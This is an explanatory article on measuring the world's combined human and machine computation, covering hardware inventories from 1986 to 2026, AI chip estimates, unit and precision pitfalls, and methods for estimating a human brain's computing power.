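# Measuring human and machine computation as one total, and using it to track technological progress

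## What the measure is and what it is meant to show

The combined total of human and machine computation is a proposed measure of how much thinking the world can do at a given date. To build it, a forecaster expresses brains and computers in one unit, elementary operations per second, and adds them:

combined total = (people × brain weight) + machine operations per second

The brain weight is the number of machine operations per second that one human brain counts as. The forecaster has to choose this conversion rate because brains, unlike machines, have no specified speed.

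The human term is far larger than the machine term if each brain counts as 10¹⁶ operations per second, the figure that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used in the appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). With 8 billion people, the human term is 8 × 10²⁵. In *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, DeLong (2026) roughly guesses that the world's machines total 10¹⁰ TOPS (trillion operations per second), which makes the machine term 10²². Machines then add only about one part in 8,000 to the human term, so the combined total is in practice a measure of population. A much smaller figure per brain would give machines a larger share of the total.

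### Where the idea comes from

New technology comes from thinking, and for most of history people did all of it. Nobody recorded how much thinking they did, but population was a rough substitute because more people have more ideas. In the model that Slate Star Codex's *1960* retells, better technology in turn supports more people. Around 1960, population growth departed from this model's prediction. Computers were spreading at about the same time, and a commenter under the copy of *1960* on the forum LessWrong connected the two, saying that humans had found another way to "replicate" themselves, through machines and organisations.

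The proposal to add human and machine computation together has no single founding text. The most explicit statement is in another LessWrong post, *Singularity and phase transition 2*. It starts from a model in which people produce science and science speeds up population growth. Such a population grows hyperbolically, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, until the formula reaches infinity at a definite date (the "singularity" of the title). Real populations stopped following this curve. The post keeps the equations but replaces the number of people with "science-producing power". Before computers the two were the same, so the model still fits the earlier data. The post prefers this change to adding extra terms, which it likens to the epicycles Ptolemy needed because he put the Earth at the centre.

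The post lists five measurable candidates for the quantities in the model. The first is computational power, the combined total, which the post describes as "human with some factor + computers". The factor is the brain weight. The second is the number of scientists plus the computing power used for science. The others are the time that people and computers spend on science, the volume of published papers and code, and the stock of all available data. A candidate passes if it shows a clear power law of the kind the model predicts. This test is lenient, because having five candidates and a conversion factor that nobody has fixed in advance leaves a good deal of room for a lucky fit. The author had no data to try the test on, and wrote "No idea" about where to find any for three of the five candidates.

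Other writers have added people and machines together for other purposes. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, modelled knowledge as growing at a rate equal to a constant human contribution plus the speed of computers. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is the most developed recent version, and adds up "total cognitive research labour" from humans and AI. It uses a different unit, the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much as the AI, so it converts machines into people by the work they do and doesn't need a figure in operations per second.

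### Operations, rates and proxies

An operation is one elementary step of a calculation. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations per second. Writers often confuse it with FLOP, which is an amount, because the abbreviations look alike.

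The combined total is a rate. It measures how much computation the world could do per second on a given day. To find how much computation the world has done since 1950, one would have to add up the rate over all the days in between. The computation used to train an AI model, by contrast, is usually given as an accumulated amount. The blog post *the singularity* (2025) puts the training of a model like GPT-4.5 at around 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP over about 100 days, which implies an average rate of 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. El Capitan, the top supercomputer in the June 2025 ranking, runs at 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and would need more than three and a half years to do the same amount of computation. This comparison is loose, because supercomputer rankings and AI training use numbers of different precision.

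Authors also count different things under similar names. Kurzweil uses calculations per second, DeLong uses TOPS, and the older statistics use instructions per second. *The singularity* counts single-bit operations and treats each FLOP as 100 of them, so a reader who compares different authors' numbers without converting them can be off by a factor of 100 because of the units alone.

Computation is an input to research, like salaries or laboratory space, and the output is new knowledge and technology. The two need not grow together. In the mailing-list exchange *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney objected to equations like Moravec's on this ground. He thought knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns diminish and coordinating ever more computers and people takes effort. Someone replied more harshly that such exercises try to reinvent fifty years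 of economic research on growth. Of the five candidates in *Singularity and phase transition 2*, the first three are inputs and the papers and code are outputs, so a clear curve in one group would not guarantee a clear curve in the other.

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of the one they care about. A good proxy moves with the thing it stands for, and does so for a reason, so that the link is likely to hold in new conditions. It must also be available sooner, or with less error, than the thing itself. The combined total of human and machine computation could plausibly track technological progress, since computers do some of the work that goes into new technology. The machine part of the total is also easier to measure than progress is, because few companies make processors and they know how many they sell. Whether the total actually moves with progress is an empirical question.

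### Three uses

People want a number like this for three purposes, and a total that serves one of them may be useless for another.

A historian of technology would use the measure to describe the past, which mainly requires a long series with the same definition at every date. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López produced the standard series for machines. They found that the world's general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58 percent a year (quoted in Mother Jones, 2011). Over the period they studied, from 1986 to 2007, this compounds to a factor of about 15,000, while world population grew by roughly a third. The more computation the measure assigns to each brain, the more closely the total follows population growth rather than the much faster growth of machine computing.

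Predicting when progress will accelerate requires further assumptions. Kurzweil multiplied his estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain by 10 billion people to get 10²⁶ for the human race, and projected that a thousand dollars would buy that much computing around 2049. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of the book that contains the appendix, records an earlier milestone, in the early 2030s, when the computing power produced each year would roughly equal that of all living brains. Kurzweil compared machines with people here but did not add them together. Forethought adds them, and its argument depends on the sum. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. Forethought estimates that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because the hardware for running models expands 2.5-fold and each unit of hardware does ten times as much. While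 the AI part is negligible, the sum grows at about 4 percent a year. Once the two parts are equal, the sum grows about thirteenfold in the following year. The forecast holds only if the AI trend lasts until that point and a larger total does produce faster progress.

Such dates can be fragile. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, by the same author as *Singularity and phase transition 2*, fitted a hyperbolic curve to data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. The author made the fit when METR published its result for the model GPT-5. Depending on the exponent, the curve ran to infinity anywhere from November 2025 to December 2027. It seemed to fit better than an ordinary exponential until a reader pointed out that the author had fitted the two curves by different methods. Under the same method, the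 exponential fitted better, with a total error of 0.107 against 0.141 for the hyperbola with an exponent of 2. The author accepted the correction and added that the underlying idea has "so far no experimental confirmation". METR's series measures task length, not computation, so the episode does not test the combined total.

The last purpose is to compare the human and machine shares today. This needs no theory of progress and no long series, but the levels have to be right. Hilbert and López compared the 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second of the world's general-purpose computers in 2007 with the 10¹⁷ nerve impulses per second that one brain can manage at most. If one instruction counts as one nerve impulse, all those computers together equalled 64 brains. The motive for the comparison may have nothing to do with technology. *Global computing capacity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum,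 is about whether artificial minds could come to matter morally more than human ones, if computing capacity is a fair guide to how much welfare there is. It predicts that the world's hardware will overtake all human brains at some time between now and the end of the 22nd century. The wide range reflects how little anyone knows about the brain weight.

### Four choices

Anyone who builds the total has to decide which machines to count. Popular Science's *All the Digital Data In the World*, reporting on Hilbert and López, gives pocket calculators 41 percent of the world's computing in 1986, and gives video-game hardware 25 percent and mobile phones 6 percent in 2007. Those shares cover only general-purpose devices. Hilbert and López also studied chips built for a single task, and AI Impacts (2016) notes that in 2007 these did 32 times as much computing as general-purpose computers, so leaving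 them out omits about 97 percent of the total. Today's counts tend to cover only AI chips; DeLong describes the research group Epoch AI as trying to do for those what Hilbert did for all computing. The total also depends on whether it measures installed capacity, meaning what the machines could compute at full speed, or what they actually compute. Naik (2014), in notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, guessed that capacity was 10 to 1,000 zettaFLOPS (a zettaFLOPS is 10²¹ FLOP/s) and that actual computing was a hundredth of that, 0.1 to 10 zettaFLOPS.

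The weight given to a brain is far less certain. The estimates in AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* run from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, with a median of 10¹⁸. At the median, all the hardware in the world at the end of 2015 amounted to between 200 and 1,500 extra people. At the lowest estimate, it could have been 50 million, or about 1 percent of the population. AI Impacts has since marked the page as out of date, but better counts of hardware will not narrow the spread, because it comes from the brain figures. These figures vary partly because they measure different things. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned an investigation into how much computation would be enough to match what a brain can do, whereas *Pocket brains* (Wheatley, 2018) uses a figure for simulating one, 3.7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. It compares this with a phone chip that performs 6 × 10¹¹,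 which makes a brain worth about 61,000 phones.

A science-only total includes just the people and machines that do research and development, because most brains and computers are not working on new technology at any given moment. Forethought counts roughly ten million working researchers among eight billion people, so this restriction makes the human term 800 times smaller. Liu's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* summarises an early example, a 1985 paper in which the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff compared human-level machines only with a community of 10,000 computer scientists.

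*The singularity* treats the copying of DNA as computation. The living world grows about 10¹⁸ grams of new cells a year, at a billionth of a gram per cell, and each cell division copies a billion base pairs at ten bit operations apiece, for a total of 3 × 10²⁹ bit operations per second. The post estimates all artificial computing at the equivalent of 30 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI processor, or 6 × 10²⁴ bit operations per second, which is 50,000 times less. Hardly anyone would say that bacteria contribute to technological progress on that scale. Anyone who leaves them out of the total therefore accepts that computation counts only when it does the right kind of work, and the same principle applies to a phone playing a video or a sleeping brain.

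The remaining choice is whether to add human and machine computation at all. Adding them treats machine operations as perfect replacements for human ones at a fixed exchange rate, however many of each there already are. Economists call the ease of replacing one input with another the elasticity of substitution, and simple addition assumes that it is infinite. On that assumption, a world with no people but enough extra chips to match our combined total should invent just as much as ours. Some economic arguments deliberately make a similar assumption. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the case for very fast growth from an expanding "total effective labor force (including AI)", with AI as a substitute for human labour. The assumption is reasonable for AI that can do a researcher's whole job, but not for a 1986 calculator, which can't discover anything without a person to use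 it.

Hoagy's *Framework for Global Intelligence* (2018) treats people and their computers as a single unit instead of adding their computation together. The unit's power to change its surroundings includes the power to design better computers. In this picture, humans become obsolete only when that power no longer depends on them at all, when no experiment, intuition or executive decision needs a person. Hoagy expects this to happen long after the first machine smarter than a human is built. Until then, the human and machine contributions are not separate quantities, and there is no fact about what share of the thinking belongs to each.

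## Counting what the machines compute

Nobody meters the world's computing, so every figure for the machine term is an estimate. Forecasters produce these estimates in two ways. An inventory takes each type of device, multiplies the number in use by the speed of one, and adds up the results. A spending estimate works back from money:

capacity = yearly hardware spending × years a machine lasts ÷ price per FLOP/s

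An inventory needs a long list of devices and comes out too low if a category is missing. A spending estimate needs only three numbers, but each is an average over machines that differ enormously in price and speed. Making both is worthwhile because a mistake in one is unlikely to turn up in the other.

### The inventory for 1986 to 2007

Hilbert and López inventoried 60 technologies, some of which only store or transmit information. They divided the rest into general-purpose computers, such as PCs, servers, phones and game consoles, and single-task ("application-specific") chips, such as graphics processors. In 2007, the general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second. Adding the single-task chips raises the total to about 2 × 10²⁰.

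Hilbert and López published their results in two papers, which give slightly different growth rates. The 58 percent a year for general-purpose capacity is from the 2011 paper, which puts application-specific growth at 83 percent, according to Naik. AI Impacts quotes 61 and 86 percent from the 2012 paper. The 2012 rates fit the published totals better. General-purpose computers did 40 percent of the world's computing in 1986, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and reaching 6.4 × 10¹⁸ in 21 years requires growth of 61 percent a year.

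Confusing the two groups causes a much larger error. In *Down in the Data Dumps*, a Scientific American interview, Hilbert said that computing capacity doubled about every 18 months and that the world's computers matched the nerve impulses of roughly one brain. The article doesn't mention that this doubling time applies only to general-purpose computers. The capacity of application-specific chips doubled every 14 months. Someone who takes the general-purpose figure of 6.4 × 10¹⁸ for all computing in 2007 underestimates the total by a factor of 30. For 1986, the same mistake gives a total that is too low by a factor of only 2.5, so the mistake also understates the growth rate.

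There is a case for deliberately excluding some application-specific chips. Naik points out that their owners can't really put them to other uses, so a chip that only decodes video adds nothing to the world's capacity for thinking. But graphics processors fall into the same group, and they later became the main hardware for AI.

The combined capacity of both groups rose from 7.3 × 10¹⁴ instructions per second in 1986 to 2.25 × 10¹⁶ in 1993, 1.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2000 and 1.96 × 10²⁰ in 2007. The annual growth rate also rose, from 63 percent between 1986 and 1993 to 87 percent between 1993 and 2000 and 95 percent between 2000 and 2007, the last period in the inventory.

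### The missing hardware of 2015

Naik extended the inventory to 2014. Assuming a doubling every 18 months, he estimated that general-purpose capacity would have grown 15- to 50-fold since 2007, with application-specific chips adding more. He based his range of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP/s for all machines at full speed on this estimate.

AI Impacts estimated what this much hardware would cost. The cheapest hardware in 2015 sold for about $3 per gigaFLOPS (a billion FLOP/s), or $1 a year if it lasted three years. At that yearly price, the hardware in Naik's range would cost between 13 and 1,300 percent of the world's annual output. In a blog post about the same research, Grace (2016) tripled Naik's figures to allow for growth since his notes and found that computers would be worth 40 to 4,000 percent of the world's wealth.

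A misreading may be one reason for the excess. Naik took 6.4 × 10¹⁸ as the computation that people actually carried out in 2007, but Hilbert and López meant what the machines could do. If he then scaled the figure up to allow for idle machines, he counted their idle capacity twice.

AI Impacts made its own estimate from hardware spending, which was between $300 billion and $1,500 billion in 2015. The range is wide because the statistics are inconsistent. The data company Statista reported $418 billion for 2012 and $987 billion for 2013, a jump AI Impacts could not explain. At $3 per gigaFLOPS, the 2015 spending buys 10²⁰ to 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and three years of such purchases come to between 3 × 10²⁰ and 1.5 × 10²¹. Spending was probably lower in the earlier years, and not everybody buys the cheapest hardware, so AI Impacts lowered the bottom of the range by a factor of four, to 7.5 × 10¹⁹.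 But this was less than Hilbert and López had found for 2007, and the world's computing capacity had presumably not fallen since then, so AI Impacts raised the bottom again. Its final range for the end of 2015 was 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

The lower end therefore repeats the 2007 inventory, so the two methods can't confirm each other there. The range also implies that the world's hardware grew by between 0 and 25 percent a year after 2007, which is puzzling because application-specific chips had been growing by 86 percent. AI Impacts suggested that prices had started falling more slowly or that people had cut their spending, but was unsure. It also checked whether the 2007 figure was too high. At 2007 prices, the hardware would have cost about a trillion dollars, or 1.5 percent of world output, which is believable.

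AI Impacts later warned on the page that its contents may have been inaccurate even for 2015. The slowdown is weak evidence because it depends on a price, a lifetime and a spending figure that could each be wrong by a factor of two or more.

Simple unit errors can also throw off an inventory. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts page tried one for November 2021. The reader noted that a personal computer performs at a few teraFLOPS (1 teraFLOPS is 10¹² FLOP/s), but wrote this down as 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. Multiplying by 4 billion computers gave 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, less than a tenth of the 2007 total. With the correct conversion, the reader's own assumptions give 1.2 × 10²² FLOP/s.

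### AI chips and phones in 2026

No one has repeated the full inventory since. Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei sell each quarter and converts them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit and explains that a chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100. (Numbers stored in eight binary digits are coarse but quick to process.) An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. The 147,645 older A100 chips that Nvidia sold in early 2022 count as 46,554 H100-equivalents.

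Companies seldom publish the number of chips they sell. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), Epoch AI therefore relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates. Its method combines the two procedures, using financial figures to help estimate the number of chips and then calculating capacity from that number. The quality of the estimates varies by company. For the last quarter of 2023, Epoch AI puts Nvidia's sales of H100s and the closely related H200s at 422,000, with a 90 percent range of 356,000 to 501,000. It calls its ranges for Huawei "relatively unprincipled" and gives no range for Amazon's chips.

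Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2022 and 2023, and to 5 million by the end of September 2024. If the last quarter of 2024 added as much as the third, the stock reached 6.3 million by the end of that year. Epoch estimates that the stock then tripled in 2025, which would bring it to about 19 million. The Decoder reported "over 15 million" in January 2026, so a reasonable range for the end of 2025 is 15 to 19 million.

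Epoch AI has published growth rates for 2026 but no new total. Its *Data Insights* reports that peak 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. If the stock kept growing at that rate until December, it stands at about 40 to 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, or 8 × 10²² to 1 × 10²³ operations per second. This figure counts every chip sold since 2022, including those since broken or scrapped, but chips from the early years are too small a share of the total for this to matter much.

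Growth has slowed since the rush that followed ChatGPT. The capacity that chipmakers added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) claims a thousandfold increase in AI computing capacity since the beginning of 2022, but Epoch's average of 3.3-fold a year implies an increase of less than 200-fold by the spring of 2026.

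Capital spending gives a rough check on estimates of chip sales. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts capital expenditures by Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the five companies had spent it all on chips at Epoch's H100 price of $25,000, they would have bought 9.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's growth rates imply that chipmakers sold 7 to 9 million to all customers that quarter. The match is partly luck. Much of the money goes on buildings and power, which makes 9.2 million too high, but newer chips cost less per operation and other companies buy chips too, which makes it too low. The price of computing also depends on the buyer. Epoch estimates that a TPU v6e, which is nearly as fast as an H100, costs Google about $4,000, so Google can buy about six times as much computing with the same money.

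AI chips provide only part of the world's machine computation. According to Second Thoughts, factories made close to 100 million graphics processors a year before ChatGPT, mostly for video games. At 6 teraFLOPS each (the speed of a 2017 Xbox), four years of that production adds up to 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

Smartphones are harder to count, since nobody has published an inventory comparable to Epoch's. If 5 billion are in use, and each performs the 6 × 10¹¹ operations per second that Wheatley gives for a 2018 phone chip, their total is 3 × 10²¹ operations per second. Recent high-end phones also contain a small AI processor that performs tens of trillions of 8-bit operations per second. If the average phone in use performed 10 trillion, all phones together would reach 5 × 10²², at least half the capacity of the AI chips. Both the number of phones and the average speed are assumptions, and the speed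 could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

### Peak speed, idle machines and units

These totals all measure installed capacity, and the share actually used varies by machine. Naik cites an estimate from Hilbert and López's 2012 paper that personal computers use 6 to 9 percent of their capacity, and one from Kurzweil that home computers use 0.1 to 1 percent. Phones must also use only a small share. If the average phone ran at full speed for half an hour a day, which is a generous assumption, phones would together use about 2 percent of their capacity.

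Counting use instead of capacity also changes the ranking. In 2007 servers and mainframes had 3 percent of general-purpose capacity but did 11 percent of the work, while PCs had 66 percent of capacity and did 52 percent of the work. Relative to its capacity, a server was used four or five times as much as a PC. The same adjustment today would shift the total further towards data centres and away from phones.

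Even a busy machine rarely reaches its peak speed. Epoch AI takes chip speeds from the manufacturers' datasheets, which give the most a chip can do under ideal conditions. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports tests of a rack of Nvidia's newest chips, the Vera Rubin NVL72. It produced 48,929 tokens (pieces of text) per second when handling 1,536 requests at once, while the same type of machine handling five requests produced 804. Its FLOP/s count is the same in both cases. Counting peak speeds makes the totals too high, but it distorts their growth only if the fraction of peak speed that machines reach changes.

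When two series are joined, the most likely source of a misleading result is a difference in precision, because chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits. An unsigned article on the website ALLPCB estimates, from limited data, that an AI chip's special circuits for 16-bit numbers run about ten times as fast as its ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. On an H100, going down to 8 bits doubles the speed again. Epoch counts 8-bit operations, whereas the AI Impacts figure for 2015 is probably in 32-bit ones. Compared directly, the two figures make the AI chips of 2026 look 50 to 500 times as powerful as all the world's hardware in 2015. Dividing by 20 to correct for precision lowers the ratio to between 3 and 25.

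The step from 2007 to 2015 has a similar flaw, because Hilbert and López counted instructions and AI Impacts counted FLOP. AI Impacts treated the two as about equal, and Naik left himself a note that the conversion needed discussion. An instruction may do no arithmetic, such as one that only moves a number from one place to another, while a single instruction on a graphics processor can trigger dozens of operations. The conversion rate therefore depends on the kind of machine and shifts as the mix of machines changes. This change of units could explain some of the puzzling slowdown after 2007, but nobody has shown how much.

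### What memory does to the count

Before a chip can do arithmetic on a number, it has to fetch the number from memory. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* works through an example with a language model of 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers the model learned in training), running on 20 H100s. To produce one token, the chips do one multiplication and one addition per parameter, 3.2 trillion operations in all, which takes about 0.05 milliseconds at peak speed. But they also have to read all 1.6 terabytes of parameters from memory, which takes 27 milliseconds, so they spend 99.8 percent of the time waiting for data.

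The remedy is to serve many users at once, so that each time the chips read the parameters, they can use them for every user. This is the main reason the Vera Rubin rack did so much better with 1,536 requests than with five. Serving many users at once helps less with AI agents, which carry out long tasks and have to keep a lot of earlier text in memory, because the chips have to store and read each agent's text separately.

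On 9 November 2026, Epoch AI published its Inference Performance Index, an attempt to measure chips by this kind of work. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) extends the comparison beyond FLOP/s to memory and communication between chips. According to the Russian trade-press article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each request comes with 262,000 tokens of earlier text already in memory, the model processes about 1,000 new ones, and the index estimates how many such requests a chip can serve at once.

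The index ranks chips quite differently than peak speed does. Epoch's sales data count an H200 as exactly one H100-equivalent because the two have the same peak speed, although the H200 has more memory. On the index, Nvidia's newer GB300 counts as eight H200s, far more than its advantage in peak 8-bit speed. The GB300's generation of chips, Blackwell, made up half of the world's peak capacity in mid-2026 but 73 percent of the world's capacity for running agents.

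The choice of measure also affects estimated growth. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, agentic capacity grew 4.6-fold (90 percent range 4.2 to 5.1), while peak 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster who used FLOP/s would have missed nearly half of the growth factor. Over the longer run, however, peak figures have overstated progress for work that depends on memory, because chip speed has doubled every 2.3 years and memory speed only every 4.1, according to ALLPCB. Much of the recent jump came from a single change of chip generation. In Epoch's model, the next change, from the GB300 to the Vera Rubin VR200, multiplies capacity by only 2.2.

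The index is itself calculated and leaves out software quality. When Epoch tested it with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half of what the index predicted. Comparisons between chips still hold if the others fall short by a similar proportion, but a test of one chip can't show whether they do. The index also rates hardware on serving a language model, and a brain has no score on that scale, so adding people and machines together requires going back to operations per second or finding another way to convert.

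The table lists the estimates by date. Only rows in the same unit are comparable, and all but one of them show installed capacity.

| Date | What it covers | Estimate per second | Range | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | All computers | 7.3 × 10¹⁴ | none given | instructions | Hilbert and López |
| 1993 | All computers | 2.25 × 10¹⁶ | none given | instructions | Hilbert and López |
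| 2000 | All computers | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | none given | instructions | Hilbert and López |
| 2007 | General-purpose computers | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | none given | instructions | Hilbert and López |
| 2007 | All computers | 2 × 10²⁰ | none given | instructions | Hilbert and López |
| 2014 | All computers | none given | 10²² to 10²⁴ | FLOP | Naik |
| 2014 | All computers, actual use | none given | 10²⁰ to 10²² | FLOP | Naik |
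| End of 2015 | All computers | none given | 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ | FLOP | AI Impacts |
| End of 2023 | AI chips sold since 2022 | 3 × 10²¹ | 2.5 × 10²¹ to 4 × 10²¹ | 8-bit operations | sum of Epoch AI's quarterly figures |
| End of 2025 | AI chips | none given | 3 × 10²² to 4 × 10²² | 8-bit operations | The Decoder; Epoch AI's growth rate |
| End of 2026 | AI chips | 9 × 10²² | 8 × 10²² to 10²³ | 8-bit operations | projection from Epoch AI's growth rate |
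| End of 2026 | Smartphones | none given | 3 × 10²¹ to 5 × 10²² | mixed | 5 billion phones at assumed speeds |

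## Converting a brain into smartphones

Estimates of the brain weight rely on indirect evidence. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020), a philosopher by training, reviewed this evidence for Open Philanthropy after talking to more than 30 experts. He warns that these experts may lean towards low figures. He sorts the estimates into four methods: counting events in the brain's wiring, scaling up from a part whose job a machine can already do, deriving an upper limit from the brain's energy supply, and comparing how much information brains and computers move internally.

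### Counting synapses and spikes

Neurons, the brain's main signalling cells, send each other brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike reaches the next cell across a junction called a synapse, where it makes that cell slightly more or less likely to fire in turn. The most common way to estimate a brain weight is to count these arrivals and decide how many operations a computer would need to reproduce the effect of each one:

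brain weight = synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike

Carlsmith starts with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses per second. The simplest model of an arrival uses a single number, the strength of the synapse, and takes about one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per arrival in case the real process is more complicated, so his total runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

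Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith's own summary, also divides this total among the brain's 10¹¹ neurons, which gives each one between 100 and a million FLOP/s for computing whether it fires. A million would be enough to run equations that track the electric currents through the cell's membrane, which Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider unnecessary. The total must also cover learning, about which he is less sure. He expects the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that drift between cells, to add little computation because they are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes.

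Estimates made with this formula can still differ enormously. Carlsmith quotes a 1996 estimate by Robert Freitas, who multiplied 10¹⁰ neurons by 1,000 synapses and 10 spikes per second. Freitas treated the resulting 10¹⁴ bits per second as 64-bit numbers, which gives a little over 10¹² operations per second. Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses, 100 spikes per second and 5 bits per spike, and counted every bit as an operation. Before rounding, his estimate is 160,000 times larger. Differences in their figures for neurons, synapses and spikes account for a factor of 500, and differences in how they converted bits into operations account for the remaining factor of 320.

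Kurzweil's higher figure, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, uses the same method. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections, 100 transactions per second and 1,000 calculations per transaction to get 10¹⁹ calculations per second. The 1,000 calculations account for signals that combine in ways simple addition would miss. The firing rate matters almost as much, since replacing his 100 transactions per second with Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 spikes per second lowers the total to between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷.

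The weakest step is estimating the number of operations per spike, because nobody knows how much of what happens inside a neuron affects the signals it sends. A 2020 attempt to imitate one neuron with an artificial neural network could imply 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain. In a 2008 study of brain emulation, Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg gave figures from 10¹⁵ for a coarse model to 10⁴³ for one that tracks individual molecules.

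More data may not settle the question. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, where they could observe every state. The methods turned up patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of its wiring since 1986. Yet as of 2020, no simulated worm behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) says that models now reproduce some specific behaviours of the worm, but it still lists which biological details a model needs as a central unresolved question.

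### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from a piece of nervous tissue whose job a program could already do, without modelling the inside of neurons. He chose the retina, the thin layer at the back of the eye. About a million fibres lead out of it, each signalling edges or movement in one small patch of the image, and it processes about ten images a second. Robot-vision programs of the time needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100, or 10⁹, instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec put the brain at 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

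Moravec checked his figure in two ways. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves like a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no measurement of this efficiency, and a different guess would have supported a different figure for a brain. His second check used memory. At one byte per synapse, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses holds 10¹⁴ bytes, and computers have usually had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, which implies a speed of about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. But this ratio reflects what computer buyers want, so it is weak evidence about brains.

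Scaling from retina to brain is the weakest step. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons instead of volume would have given him 10¹². Open Philanthropy gives scaling factors from 1,000 to a million, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Applying these factors to Moravec's estimate for the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵.

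Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina performs other tasks, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different lighting. Neural networks that predict its output more fully need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives these results little weight because the networks may use far more computation than the tasks require.

Starting from the visual cortex, where the brain begins to process signals from the eyes, gives a lower estimate. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture, so classifying ten pictures a second takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The visual cortex has about 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, and scaling up by that share alone gives 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. This is probably much too low, because the network just sorts pictures into 1,000 categories,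 while the visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning.

Kurzweil's standard figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second is also an estimate of this type, since he meant it to cover a functional simulation of every brain region. Carlsmith lists two of the examples in Kurzweil's book. A model of how people locate sounds scales up to 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain, and a simulation of 10⁴ neurons in the cerebellum, which requires 10⁸ calculations per second, scales up to 10¹⁵. Kurzweil's figure therefore includes a margin of at least a factor of ten over these estimates.

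### An energy ceiling

Some kinds of computation require a minimum amount of energy. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which limits how many bits it can erase per second. Carlsmith cites a 2016 calculation by Sandberg, who divided 20 watts by 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit and got a limit of 1.6 × 10²² operations per second. But the formula gives 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, which lowers the limit to about 7 × 10²¹.

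The weakest step is converting erased bits to FLOP. The ceiling holds only if imitating a process in the brain never takes more FLOP than the number of bits the process erases, and a process that erases few bits might take many FLOP to imitate. Carlsmith doesn't think the method is conclusive, although several of the experts he consulted were confident in similar arguments. He thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

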